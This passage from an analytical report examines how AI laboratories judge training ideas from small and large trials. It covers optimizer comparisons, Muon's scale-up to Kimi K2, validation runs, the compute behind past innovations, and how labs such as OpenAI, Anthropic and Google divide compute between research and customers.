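Researchers had evidence by 2022 that the best design at one size may not be the best at another. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained ten kinds of model at a range of sizes, including the standard transformer, versions with forms of attention that need less computation, and designs that replace attention altogether. The models improved at different rates as they grew, and the best kind changed with size. In the formula for loss, they had different values of *b* as well as of *a*, so their curves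 could cross. Testing all ten at one small size would have shown which was best at that size, but little about how they performed at other sizes.

The problem is milder with optimizers, where a gain shrinks but doesn't disappear. AdamW has been the standard optimizer for years, although the developers of many rivals have claimed that theirs train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast. Wen and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the models on 20 to 160 tokens per parameter, which is one to eight times the ratio that Chinchilla, an influential 2022 scaling study, found best for a given compute budget.

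Much of the advantage claimed for rival optimizers came from weak baselines. Wen and colleagues took a set of AdamW settings that several earlier studies had used for a model of about 100 million parameters, and made training twice as fast by changing only the learning rate. A rival that had beaten the original settings by a factor of two might therefore have had no advantage over better-tuned AdamW. Using the same settings for both optimizers is no fairer, because even similar optimizers can need very different settings.

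After careful tuning, the best optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models, but only about 1.1 times as fast on models of 1.2 billion parameters. If the advantage kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase in size, it would disappear at around 2.5 billion parameters, far below the size of frontier models. Four model sizes are too few to establish that trend, and the advantage might instead level off at 1.1, which would still save about $90 million on a billion-dollar run.

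The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. The optimizer Muon did best when models saw relatively little data, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times the Chinchilla amount. The ranking could also change during a run, because developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and one optimizer's loss can then drop below another's. A developer who stops a trial early to save money can therefore choose the wrong optimizer, even if the trial is otherwise the right size.

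Semenov and colleagues published a rival comparison at about the same time and found that two variants of AdamW beat Muon. Wen and colleagues think much of the disagreement comes from batch size, the amount of text the model processes between adjustments. Semenov and colleagues did their most careful tuning with batches of at most 100,000 tokens, which suited the one to eight H100s they seem to have used. Wen and colleagues had the equivalent of about 12 H100s and used batches of at least 400,000 tokens. If Wen and colleagues are right, the amount of hardware affected which optimizer looked best. Both groups had far less hardware than a frontier cluster.

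Despite these results, small trials are useful for deciding what to test next, though they are a poor basis for a billion-dollar commitment. Muon still beat AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters, so in that comparison the small trials identified the better optimizer but misjudged the size of its advantage. Small trials can also lead a laboratory to reject an idea that would have worked in a large model. This error is harder to detect, because the laboratory rarely learns what the idea would have done at that scale. It may also be the more serious error, since *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributed most past gains to changes whose benefits grow with scale.

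### Muon, from speed contests to Kimi K2

Muon is one of the few training ideas whose whole path from a cheap test to a trillion-parameter model is public. While AdamW adjusts each parameter separately, Muon works on matrices, or grids, of parameters and evens out each update so that a few directions do not dominate it.

Keller Jordan and his collaborators introduced it in 2024 through public speed contests. In the best-known contest, entrants train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight H100 chips. An entry took less than an hour, so it cost under $20 at $2.50 per chip-hour. Anyone can enter a better-tuned version of the old method, which makes it hard for a new method to win just because the baseline was weak. But the contest rewards speed on one small model, and its rules don't test whether the gain lasts at larger scale.

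Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, scaled up Muon in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (2025). Its researchers first had to add weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, and rescale the updates for matrices of different shapes. They reported that the new version was about twice as compute-efficient as AdamW. Wen and colleagues point out that this comparison covered only the Chinchilla amount of data, whereas commercial models often train on far more.

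The next step was Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. In attention, a model calculates how much a token should draw on each earlier one by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys, to get scores, which it then converts into weights. In Moonshot's medium-sized tests with Muon, the largest scores kept growing. According to *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025), such an "explosion" concentrates attention too heavily on a few tokens and makes the updates to the parameters spike. In the worst case, the loss shoots up and the run is ruined.

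Moonshot's repair, QK-Clip, checks the largest score in each attention unit after every update. If the score is above 100, QK-Clip shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys to bring it back to 100. For a score of 400, it halves both sets of parameters, which cuts their product, and so the score, to a quarter. Moonshot called the combination of Muon and QK-Clip "MuonClip" and reported that K2 trained on 15.5 trillion tokens without a sudden jump in loss.

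K2's final run took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb for training compute, and would cost around $5 million at the rates in the worked example. That is half the price of one third-round trial in the funnel. A leading laboratory could therefore afford to test Muon at K2's scale many times, but K2's run does not show whether Muon would still work in a run a hundred times larger.

Later work suggests that some faults that seem to appear only in large models can also appear in small ones trained for long enough. *An Isotropy-Preserving Spectral Cap for Muon* (2026) describes a run with Muon on a model the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters. Its loss began to rise slowly after 80,000 steps, and the run crashed at about 104,000. A second run, identical except for a cap on the queries and keys, had a stable loss over the same period. At 327,000 tokens per step, the crash came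 after 34 billion tokens, or about 270 per parameter. A trial with the Chinchilla amount of data would have ended before step 8,000, long before the loss began to rise.

In this case, the fault depended on how long the model trained, and finding it would have taken roughly 20 chip-hours. Other small models trained with Muon have not had the problem. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* ruled out exploding scores as an explanation for the paper's results, in a small model that used a different method of keeping attention stable. Large scores are not always dangerous. The model in *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) had 7 billion parameters and scores of up to 4,800 before its additional training, far above Moonshot's limit of 100. The scores barely grew during that training, with either Muon or AdamW,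 and the model did not need QK-Clip.

A small test can use a small model or a short run, and the two miss different faults. A laboratory that suspects instability can train a tiny model for an unusually long time, which takes little compute. But it has to know what to look for, and Moonshot learned that from a larger run.

### The last test before the final run

Even a lab with good scaling laws has reason to do a large validation run, which tests the complete recipe at near-frontier scale before the final run. Earlier trials mostly test ideas separately or in small groups, and changes that help separately can interfere with each other. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips also fails in ways that a small one does not. SmolLM3's team discovered its unexpected scaling problem only during the final run and lost a trillion tokens of training.

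A validation run also shortens the extrapolation. In the worked example, the small trials could not distinguish a good idea from one that would make the target run slightly worse. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the target, would show that the bad version's multiplier had fallen from 1.5 to 1.04. Seeing this without also running the old recipe at the same scale would require predicting the old recipe's loss very accurately.

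If a $100 million validation run would reliably catch any fault that could ruin a $1 billion final run, it is worth its price when the chance of such a fault is more than 10 percent. Most faults waste only part of a run, so catching one usually saves less than $1 billion, but it can also prevent the product delays and tied-up chips that result from a failed final run.

In an interview in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apparently described how large this validation has become, but a report by the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 gives two different versions of his remark. Its headline, *18个月前整个OpenAI的算力，如今只够训练一次*, says that all the compute OpenAI had 18 months earlier would now be enough for only one training run. The text says instead that the validation work before a large training run now uses as much compute as training an entire model did 18 months earlier.

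The original is probably an episode of the podcast Invest Like the Best. The episode's chapter list includes a segment of under 90 seconds called "Bottlenecks: Compute, Research, Data", which matches the topics in the Chinese summary. A longer article on the same site, 龙's *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, names the podcast as the source for its account of an Altman interview. *Sam Altman*, a summary in the newsletter The AI Corner, also reports him describing a revival of research ideas over the previous six months, as the Chinese report does. None of these gives his exact words about validation, so the match is an inference and the remark remains second-hand.

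Known trends do not show which version is right. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, which implies about an elevenfold increase in 18 months. If validation used as much compute as the final run of 18 months ago, it would be about a tenth the size of the new final run, as in the funnel. But final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024, so a run eleven times as large could also use roughly as much compute as that year's entire research and development compute budget, which is close to the headline's claim.

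If the version in the text is correct, OpenAI's validation now costs as much as an entire frontier training run did a year and a half earlier. The Chinese phrase means "validation work", which could be a single large run or many smaller ones. Either would suggest that OpenAI does not trust small trials enough to go straight from them to a final run. According to the same summary, Altman said that OpenAI was first short of ideas, then of compute, and later of good data, and that compute is still its main bottleneck even though ideas have recently become more plentiful.

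## How much compute past advances needed

The published record suggests that few advances in training needed a near-frontier experiment, which only a handful of companies could have run. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, in a paper whose training runs used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Repeating all of those runs would cost about $70 at $2.50 per H100-hour, the rate in the earlier worked example.

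### The cost of 36 innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated how much compute it took to develop the transformer and 35 other innovations. He wanted to know whether governments could slow AI progress by limiting the compute available to researchers. He chose two open models whose developers describe their training in detail, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and listed the pretraining ideas used in them or their predecessors. For each idea, he added up the compute used for every training run in the paper that introduced it, including runs that tested variations.

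Nine of the 36 advances needed almost no training compute. Most of these are faster ways of doing the same mathematics, such as splitting a calculation across many chips, so researchers only had to check the speed. The table shows how many of Barnett's entries would have fit within various limits on total compute.

| Limit on compute (FLOP) | Cost at the limit | Innovations within it | Innovations from 2024 within it |
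|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | $1,700 | 18 of 36 | 0 of 8 |
| 10²² | $17,000 | 24 of 36 | 1 of 8 |
| 10²³ | $170,000 | 29 of 36 | 3 of 8 |
| 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

Of the 36 papers, a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once used the most compute, 3.85 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 270,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the largest Llama 3 model took 30.84 million GPU-hours. Each of the 36 papers therefore used less than 1 percent as much compute as that model, which benefited from them.

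Barnett concluded that limits on compute alone probably would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the last column of the table shows that the innovations that needed little compute are mostly old. Among innovations that took a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips were getting cheaper. If that continues, the median will reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a limit at that level might slow progress. But at $1.7 million, that much compute is a small expense for a leading laboratory. The largest training runs have also grown about fivefold a year, so the experiments behind successful ideas have shrunk by about half each year relative to those runs.

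Access to enough hardware can be a barrier even when an experiment uses little total compute. One method of dividing a model among chips took a negligible amount of computation, but its developers tested it on hardware as fast as about 480 H100s. Renting that many would cost $1,200 an hour, if a provider would rent them for so short a time. Barnett estimates that a limit of eight H100s would have ruled out about half the innovations, but his table has hardware figures for only 23 of the innovations and for none of the eight from 2024.

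The estimates also leave out failed attempts that never reached a published paper, and most of the later work of showing that an idea works at scale. Muon, for example, needed fixes before Moonshot could train Kimi K2 with it. Barnett's figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute researchers used. Even if the true amounts were ten times higher, the most expensive innovation would have cost about $7 million, less than 1% of the cost of a billion-dollar trial.

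### Gains that grow with scale

Barnett's count weights every innovation equally, although a few may have contributed most of the progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates how much each one contributed. It starts with ablations, experiments that remove or reverse one component of a model to measure what that component adds. These experiments used a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss.

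Most components made little difference. A newer activation function, a formula applied to the model's intermediate results, had a multiplier of 1.17. A better way of representing the order of tokens had a multiplier of 1.44, and changes to the learning-rate schedule saved less than 5 percent. Multiplying the separate gains from four changes predicted that a model without them would need 3.55 times as much compute, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, it needed only 1.33 times as much. They suggest that old components work better with each other than with new ones, much as a Model T engine would work better in a Model T than in a modern car.

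The researchers then compared their modern transformer with an LSTM, an older type of language model that reads text one token at a time. At this tiny scale, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient. Including estimates from other studies for better data, better tokenization and designs that use only some of their parameters on each token raised the total gain to about 76-fold. But Ho and colleagues had used the performance of real models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

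To look for the missing gains, the researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at a dozen or more sizes each, up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a loss curve to each family. The exponent *b* from the earlier loss formula was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the modern transformer. That difference makes the transformer's advantage grow with scale. Suppose the old design reaches a certain loss with compute *C* and the new one reaches it with *C*′. Setting the reducible parts of their losses equal gives

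*a*₁*C*^(−*b*₁) = *a*₂*C*′^(−*b*₂)

so *C*′ is proportional to *C*^(*b*₁/*b*₂), and the multiplier *C*/*C*′ is proportional to *C*^(1 − *b*₁/*b*₂). With these exponents, the multiplier grows as *C*^0.28 and nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the paper's figure for a leading run in 2023, switching from LSTMs to transformers multiplies efficiency by 352. A better balance between model size and training data multiplies it by another 3.7, and everything else combined by only 2.6. The apparent rate of progress therefore depends on the baseline. The efficiency of recent models rises by about 63 percent a year relative to LSTMs but does not rise at all relative to ordinary transformers.

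The extrapolation is the weak point. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the projection covers about five orders of magnitude, and the relationship might change over that range. In the original paper's sensitivity test, making the difference between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller gave a total gain of anywhere from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curve held in place at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in every case the researchers tried, so that conclusion is more reliable than any particular multiplier.

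Better data may explain some of the missing gains. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026) describes an experiment that combined model recipes and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newest data gave a multiplier of 12 and the newest recipe gave 3.7. A run of that size costs about $17, which suggests that data ideas are cheap to test, though the post warns that careful filtering may help small models most, because large ones have room to learn from mediocre text too. It also argues that many recipe changes were valuable mainly because they stopped large runs from breaking down, which a $17 run could not show.

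### When a small test shows nothing

The change in the balance between model size and data shows how a valuable idea can be invisible in a small test. In 2020, OpenAI researchers recommended using most of any extra compute to make models larger. The Chinchilla study of 2022 found that developers should increase the amount of training data about as fast as the number of parameters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* derives a formula for the benefit of switching to the newer rule, which gives these values:

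| Compute under the old rule (FLOP) | Cost of the run | Multiplier from the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | $17 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | $170 | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | $1,700 | 1.8 |
| 10²² | $17,000 | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | $170,000 | 7.3 |

A researcher who compared the rules at 10¹⁹ FLOP would see no difference and might reasonably stop investigating. The formula assumes that Chinchilla's scaling law is correct, so it is not independent evidence of the gain's size. The example still illustrates the paper's warning that a shortage of compute can keep researchers from discovering an improvement as well as from using it. The paper also suggests that some ideas might make small models worse but large ones better.

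Sanderson and colleagues may have observed the first half of that pattern. They tested several changes on models of about 50 million and 110 million parameters. In the smaller model, a form of attention in which all the attention units share the same stored data had a multiplier of 0.67, which means it wasted compute. Sparse attention, which lets each token draw on only some of the earlier ones, had a multiplier of 0.52. In the larger model, the two multipliers rose to 0.93 and 0.96. A laboratory that stopped at 50 million parameters would have rejected both changes, but developers of large models have since adopted the first because it makes a finished model cheaper to run.

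This evidence is suggestive but weak, because two model sizes cannot establish a trend and neither change beat the unmodified model. The results also seem inconsistent. At the larger size, both changes ended with a lower loss than the unmodified model, which should give a multiplier of at least 1 by the study's definition.

The transformer, the most important scale-dependent idea, was already several times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP, which one H100 could finish in a few seconds. Its advantage grew with scale, but researchers did not need large runs to notice it. The Chinchilla rule was harder to find, and Barnett puts the study's compute at 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, among the highest in his catalogue. Even so, the table suggests that a few runs of 10²¹ FLOP could have revealed a large gain for several thousand dollars, at least to someone who knew what to compare.

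Chinchilla may therefore have used far more compute than the discovery required. Barnett makes the same point about his whole sample. Researchers with larger clusters tended to run larger experiments, but with less compute they might have used smaller models or stopped unpromising runs sooner. This makes rising compute use weak evidence that new ideas have become harder to test.

But more compute can make up for less careful research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical in which nobody discovered the transformer until 2026. At today's scale, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly miss it. In a small trial, poor settings might hide that advantage completely. A laboratory that can run larger trials may therefore recognise good ideas sooner, even if a perfectly tuned small trial would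 have been enough.

### The ideas that left no record

Both studies cover only ideas that succeeded, so they leave out any that nobody could afford to test. Barnett included only innovations that developers had published and built into leading open models, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines well-known changes of the same kind.

This bias could be large. Suppose researchers have a hundred valuable ideas, of which 50 show their worth in a $1,000 trial and 50 only in a $100 million trial. They test all of the first group but can afford to test only two of the second, so they miss 48 good ideas. Yet 96 percent of the 52 advances on record needed only a $1,000 trial, so large trials appear to matter very little. The record would look almost the same if only two valuable ideas had ever needed a large trial, so counting past successes cannot distinguish between the two cases.

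We can learn a little more from ideas that succeeded after a long delay. Sanderson and colleagues trace mixture of experts, a design that sends each token through only a few specialised parts of the model, back to 1991. It worked in fairly small models by 2017 but became common only in very large ones. Forethought cites two studies that estimate its multiplier at 7 and 20, compared with 2 in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Both studies found that the gain grows with compute, as we would expect if the design caught on late because trials had to become cheaper first. But the design also needed better ways to divide the work among chips and keep all the experts busy, so a lack of compute explains at most part of the delay.

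Future ideas may also depend less on scale than past ones did. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers found methods suited to large runs because laboratories kept making their runs larger. If compute stopped growing, researchers might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as academic groups already do to some extent. No leading laboratory has tried this, so there is little evidence of how much progress it would bring. Still, although 88 percent of past gains depended on scale, it does not follow that a compute shortage would prevent 88 percent of future gains.

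### Orion and Behemoth

Two expensive projects show what laboratories can learn from very large runs that disappoint. The first was Orion, which OpenAI intended to release as GPT-5. Deepa Seetharaman reported in the Wall Street Journal in December 2024 that it had been in development for more than 18 months. According to the excerpt in OODA Loop's *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had done at least two large training runs, each lasting months, and each had run into new problems and fallen short of researchers' hopes. People close to the project said Orion was at best better than OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

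A six-month training run can cost around half a billion dollars in computing, according to an estimate in the article based on public and private sources. OpenAI did not disclose what it had paid. At $850,000 each, $500 million would buy nearly 600 reinforcement learning runs the size of the 100,000-chip-hour ScaleRL run.

The money did buy some information, because the first run was in effect a near-frontier experiment. According to TechSpot, it was slower than expected, which suggested to OpenAI that a larger run would take far too long. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's GPT-5 Model Reportedly Behind Schedule With Uncertain Future* reports another problem, that the world might not contain enough data to make the model as capable as OpenAI wanted. OpenAI has not published an account of the runs, so outsiders cannot tell whether cheaper trials would have revealed either problem.

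In February 2025, OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and it later used the name GPT-5 for a different model. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 cost customers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o, and that OpenAI had not decided whether to keep offering it to outside developers. Fortune also described GPT-4.5 as the last model OpenAI would build with the pretraining method behind ChatGPT. Reasoning models still go through pretraining, so the change was probably that OpenAI relied less on pretraining for further gains.

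Much less is public about the cost of Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. It had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta designed it partly to teach smaller models (Crouse, 2025, *Meta Delays Its Next Big AI Launch*). If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the rule of thumb gives about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $90 million at the worked example's rates. In April 2025, Meta called it "one of the smartest LLMs in the world" (RTÉ). By May, Meta had moved its internal release target from April to June and then to the autumn or later.

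Meta reportedly delayed Behemoth because engineers were struggling to improve it substantially and some staff doubted that it was enough of an advance to release. These details come from unnamed people who spoke to the Wall Street Journal, and Meta did not comment, according to Fortune's *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout* (2025). The headline of The Decoder's *Meta's Behemoth AI model delay signals struggles to match new paradigms* links the delay to newer training methods, but that is the outlet's interpretation. A poor training recipe, poor data or a fault in the training run could produce the same disappointing result, and the public reports don't give enough detail to distinguish between these causes.

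Both projects mainly tested whether a much larger model would be much better, so they are little evidence of how many new ideas need a large trial. They show that a laboratory can spend heavily on one run and still have to look elsewhere for progress. OpenAI had already started looking elsewhere. It introduced its first reasoning model three months before the Wall Street Journal's report on Orion, so Orion's problems cannot have started that work, though they may have made it more urgent.

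*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate by Ho and Berg that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, although these models cost more to run. For a model that cost $500 million to pretrain, getting the same improvement from pretraining alone would take a $5 billion run.

A trial of reasoning could use far less compute than that. Barnett notes that the stages after pretraining generally used much less compute, at least until laboratories began to expand reinforcement learning. But the trial has to start with a capable model, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that already succeeds some of the time. With 16 attempts at a problem, a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time has an 81 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 0.1 percent of the time has only a 1.6 percent chance,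 so it usually learns nothing from its attempts. The same experiment can therefore take little additional compute for a laboratory that already has a strong model, but be out of reach for a group that would have to train one first.

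## How laboratories decide which ideas get compute

Even at a company with hundreds of thousands of chips, a researcher with a promising idea has to compete for them. The same chips could do the final training of the next model, answer customers' requests, or run AI agents that write code and carry out research tasks. Agents need chips to run on and more chips for any trials they start.

Companies can't quickly end this competition by buying more compute. Anthropic bought its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that laboratories often have to buy before they know how much demand they will have. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in early 2026 that a company could go bankrupt from buying too much compute if it planned for tenfold growth and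 got fivefold, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026).

Over a few months, a laboratory's stock of chips is roughly fixed, so giving one team more usually leaves less for another. The laboratory can add chips on short-term contracts, but at a higher price. Anthropic spent about $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026. About half went to short-term capacity, which cost significantly more than its multiyear deals, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026).

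### Where the compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on compute to serve users and $5 billion on research and development (R&D) compute. The R&D figure covers experiments, final training runs, basic research, the generation of artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Only about $500 million of it went to final training runs of released models. The other $4.5 billion was about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute spending. Experiments accounted for part of that $4.5 billion, but outsiders don't know how much.

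These figures come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so they include a projection for the last quarter. OpenAI reported $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but it was spreading the research cost over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule, so it doubled the research figure. Without that adjustment, final runs would make up about 12 percent of R&D compute instead of 10, and with a three-year schedule they would make up 8. The share depends more on the cost of GPT-4.5. If that run cost $1.2 billion, the top of Epoch AI's range, it alone would account for about a quarter of R&D compute.

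Final training runs also took a minority of R&D compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 12.3 percent for Z.ai and 22.6 percent for MiniMax, each over a year ending in 2025. They suggest that companies behind the frontier may need fewer trials because they can copy what the leaders have learned. Fewer trials would raise the final runs' share, which would explain MiniMax's figure but not Z.ai's. MiniMax's figure falls to 12.2 percent when its Hailuo video models are excluded.

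Epoch AI cites a projection that OpenAI would spend about $9 billion on R&D compute in 2025. It also reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on all compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. On those numbers, R&D's share of compute spending fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to just over half in 2025. But the fall may not be real, because the two 2025 figures come from different sources and one is a projection.

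Anthropic's finances are clearer because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. The table's first two rows come from the prospectus, and the last two are estimates by Tom's Hardware.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, including infrastructure | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
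| Free access to Claude, at most | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |

Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between these two periods, yet the share of its compute that went to training, research and internal use rose from about half to two-thirds. Customers did not crowd out research, at least in total, and if anything research took compute that customers would have used. Anthropic told investors that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute, and Axios described paying customers facing usage limits and outages.

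The last row includes final runs and Anthropic's own use of Claude as well as experiments. If final runs took 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the total, as they did of R&D compute at the other three companies, $4.6 billion to $5.4 billion was left for everything else. A billion-dollar trial would have used about a fifth of that remainder. Anthropic could have paid for one in those six months, but only by cutting other research heavily or buying more compute.

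Compute also costs laboratories more than their staff do. Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in total operating expenses on compute and infrastructure in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026). That is about 1.4 times what it spent on everything else, including all staff. In the first nine months of 2026, it spent $18.8 billion out of $34.5 billion on compute, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026), or 1.2 times everything else. The ratio of compute to staff costs alone must be higher in both years, because "everything else" includes items such as fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude. Those fees rose by $2.7 billion in the first half of 2026, so the lower ratio doesn't show that staff costs grew relative to compute.

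Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its third-quarter compute spending was about $1.9 million per employee. In a year, headcount had grown about 170 percent and quarterly compute spending 382 percent, so compute spending per employee rose almost 80 percent, partly because short-term capacity became more expensive.

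### When a large trial pays

A laboratory can compare the price of a trial with what it would save if the idea worked. Suppose the trial costs *T*, the idea has a compute multiplier of *m*, and the laboratory plans to spend *S* on training that could use it. If the idea works, the same training costs only *S*/*m*, so success saves *S*(1 − 1/*m*). With a probability *p* of success, the trial pays for itself on average when

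*p* > *T* ÷ [*S*(1 − 1/*m*)]

If *S* is $10 billion and *m* is 1.5, a successful trial saves $3.3 billion, so a trial that costs $1 billion breaks even at a 30 percent chance of success. If *m* is 2, a successful trial saves $5 billion and the break-even chance is 20 percent. The table gives the break-even chance for other values.

| Planned training spending | *m* = 1.1 | *m* = 1.5 | *m* = 2 | *m* = 10 |
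|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | never pays | never pays | never pays | never pays |
| $5 billion | never pays | 60% | 40% | 22% |
| $10 billion | never pays | 30% | 20% | 11% |
| $50 billion | 22% | 6% | 4% | 2% |

The result depends heavily on what counts as *S*. OpenAI's final runs cost about $500 million in 2024, so a billion-dollar trial could not have paid for itself through cheaper final runs that year, even if it was certain to succeed. If the idea had also made all of OpenAI's other R&D compute more productive, *S* would have been $5 billion. If final runs stayed at a tenth of R&D compute, spending $10 billion on them would imply about $100 billion of R&D compute, twice OpenAI's whole compute commitment for 2026. To justify the trial, a laboratory would probably have to count several years of training, or include the trials that the idea would make cheaper. Counting several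 years is risky because a better idea may appear in the meantime.

A positive result from a cheap trial can raise *p* enough to make an expensive trial worthwhile. Take an idea with a multiplier of 2, a 10 percent chance of working and planned spending of $10 billion. A $1 billion trial would save $500 million on average, which is less than it costs. Suppose a $10 million trial would give a positive result for 90 percent of good ideas and 20 percent of bad ones. After a positive result, the chance that the idea works is one in three, and the large trial would save an average of $670 million more than it costs. The laboratory gets that result 27 percent of the time, so the two-stage plan is worth about $170 million on average, net of the small trial's cost. If the small trial were no better than chance, *p* would stay at 10 percent and the laboratory should not run the large one.

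The formula can understate the value of a success, because laboratories usually spend the savings on a better model. Matching that model with the old method would cost *mS*, which is *S*(*m* − 1) more than planned. If *S* is $10 billion, the extra cost is $5 billion for a multiplier of 1.5 and $10 billion for a multiplier of 2. If the improvement is worth that much, the break-even chances fall to 20 and 10 percent. The extra cost is an upper limit on the value of a pure efficiency gain, since the laboratory might never have bought the improvement at the old price. But an idea could also give a model a new ability that the old method would not produce at any price, and *m* does not measure the value of that ability. The trial may also recover some of its cost by producing a model good enough to sell.

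Laboratories have less reason to test an idea first if their rivals can copy it. Denain and Wu describe how ideas spread through publications and rumours, and how competitors can train on a leading model's outputs or learn just from knowing that something is possible. Suppose five laboratories each plan to spend $10 billion on training, and all of them can copy a successful idea for free. With a multiplier of 1.5, a success saves the group $16.7 billion, so the trial is worth paying for collectively if it has at least a 6 percent chance of success. The laboratory that pays for the trial still needs at least a 30 percent chance, unless it values a short lead over its rivals. An idea with a 15 percent chance could therefore go untested even though it would be a good investment for the industry.

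A trial can also cost far more than the rent on its chips if those chips would otherwise have served customers. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in revenue and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, or about $6.80 of revenue per dollar spent. At that rate, a billion-dollar trial would displace $6.8 billion in revenue, which is more than the $5 billion saving from an idea with a multiplier of 2. This probably overstates the loss, because additional customers may pay less than the average and Anthropic gives part of its revenue to resellers. Anthropic put most of its compute into R&D anyway, so its managers presumably expect research to earn at least as much later. A new trial therefore competes with other valuable research as well as with customers.

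### Google's queue for chips

Bloomberg described how this competition works inside Google in a May 2026 story, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit*. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then a researcher in Google's AI laboratory, photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini, Google's main AI model, who was winning. Neither Gemini nor rival models could tell. Dai became convinced that AI needed to get better at understanding images. He discussed the idea with colleagues but soon concluded that he would not get enough compute to pursue it at Google, so he left and founded a company.

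Google once gave its researchers more freedom. At Google Brain, one of its two AI laboratories until they merged in 2023, each researcher received credits to spend on chips in an internal market where prices rose and fell with demand. Anna Goldie, a former researcher there, recalled that colleagues pooled their credits and used those of teammates who were asleep or on holiday. A group could therefore test an idea without persuading senior managers that it was worthwhile. Most models were also smaller then, so a meaningful experiment needed less compute.

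Google still has a pool of compute for individual researchers, but Dai said it shrinks when the company is training a large model. In 2024, Google paused some research projects for about three months because of one such run, and some people abandoned their work. Dai said researchers who want more compute now often choose short-term questions whose answers might improve the next version of Gemini, because it is easier to get managers to support those. Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, said researchers at top laboratories who don't work on language models risk having no chips.

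Research projects compete with paying customers for chips. Google uses its own AI chips, called TPUs, in its search business and also rents them out. Oren Etzioni, a veteran AI researcher at the University of Washington, said that "every TPU has three suitors" and that a speculative project struggles to compete with a customer who brings in revenue. Google Cloud's backlog of contracted work had nearly doubled in a quarter to more than $460 billion.

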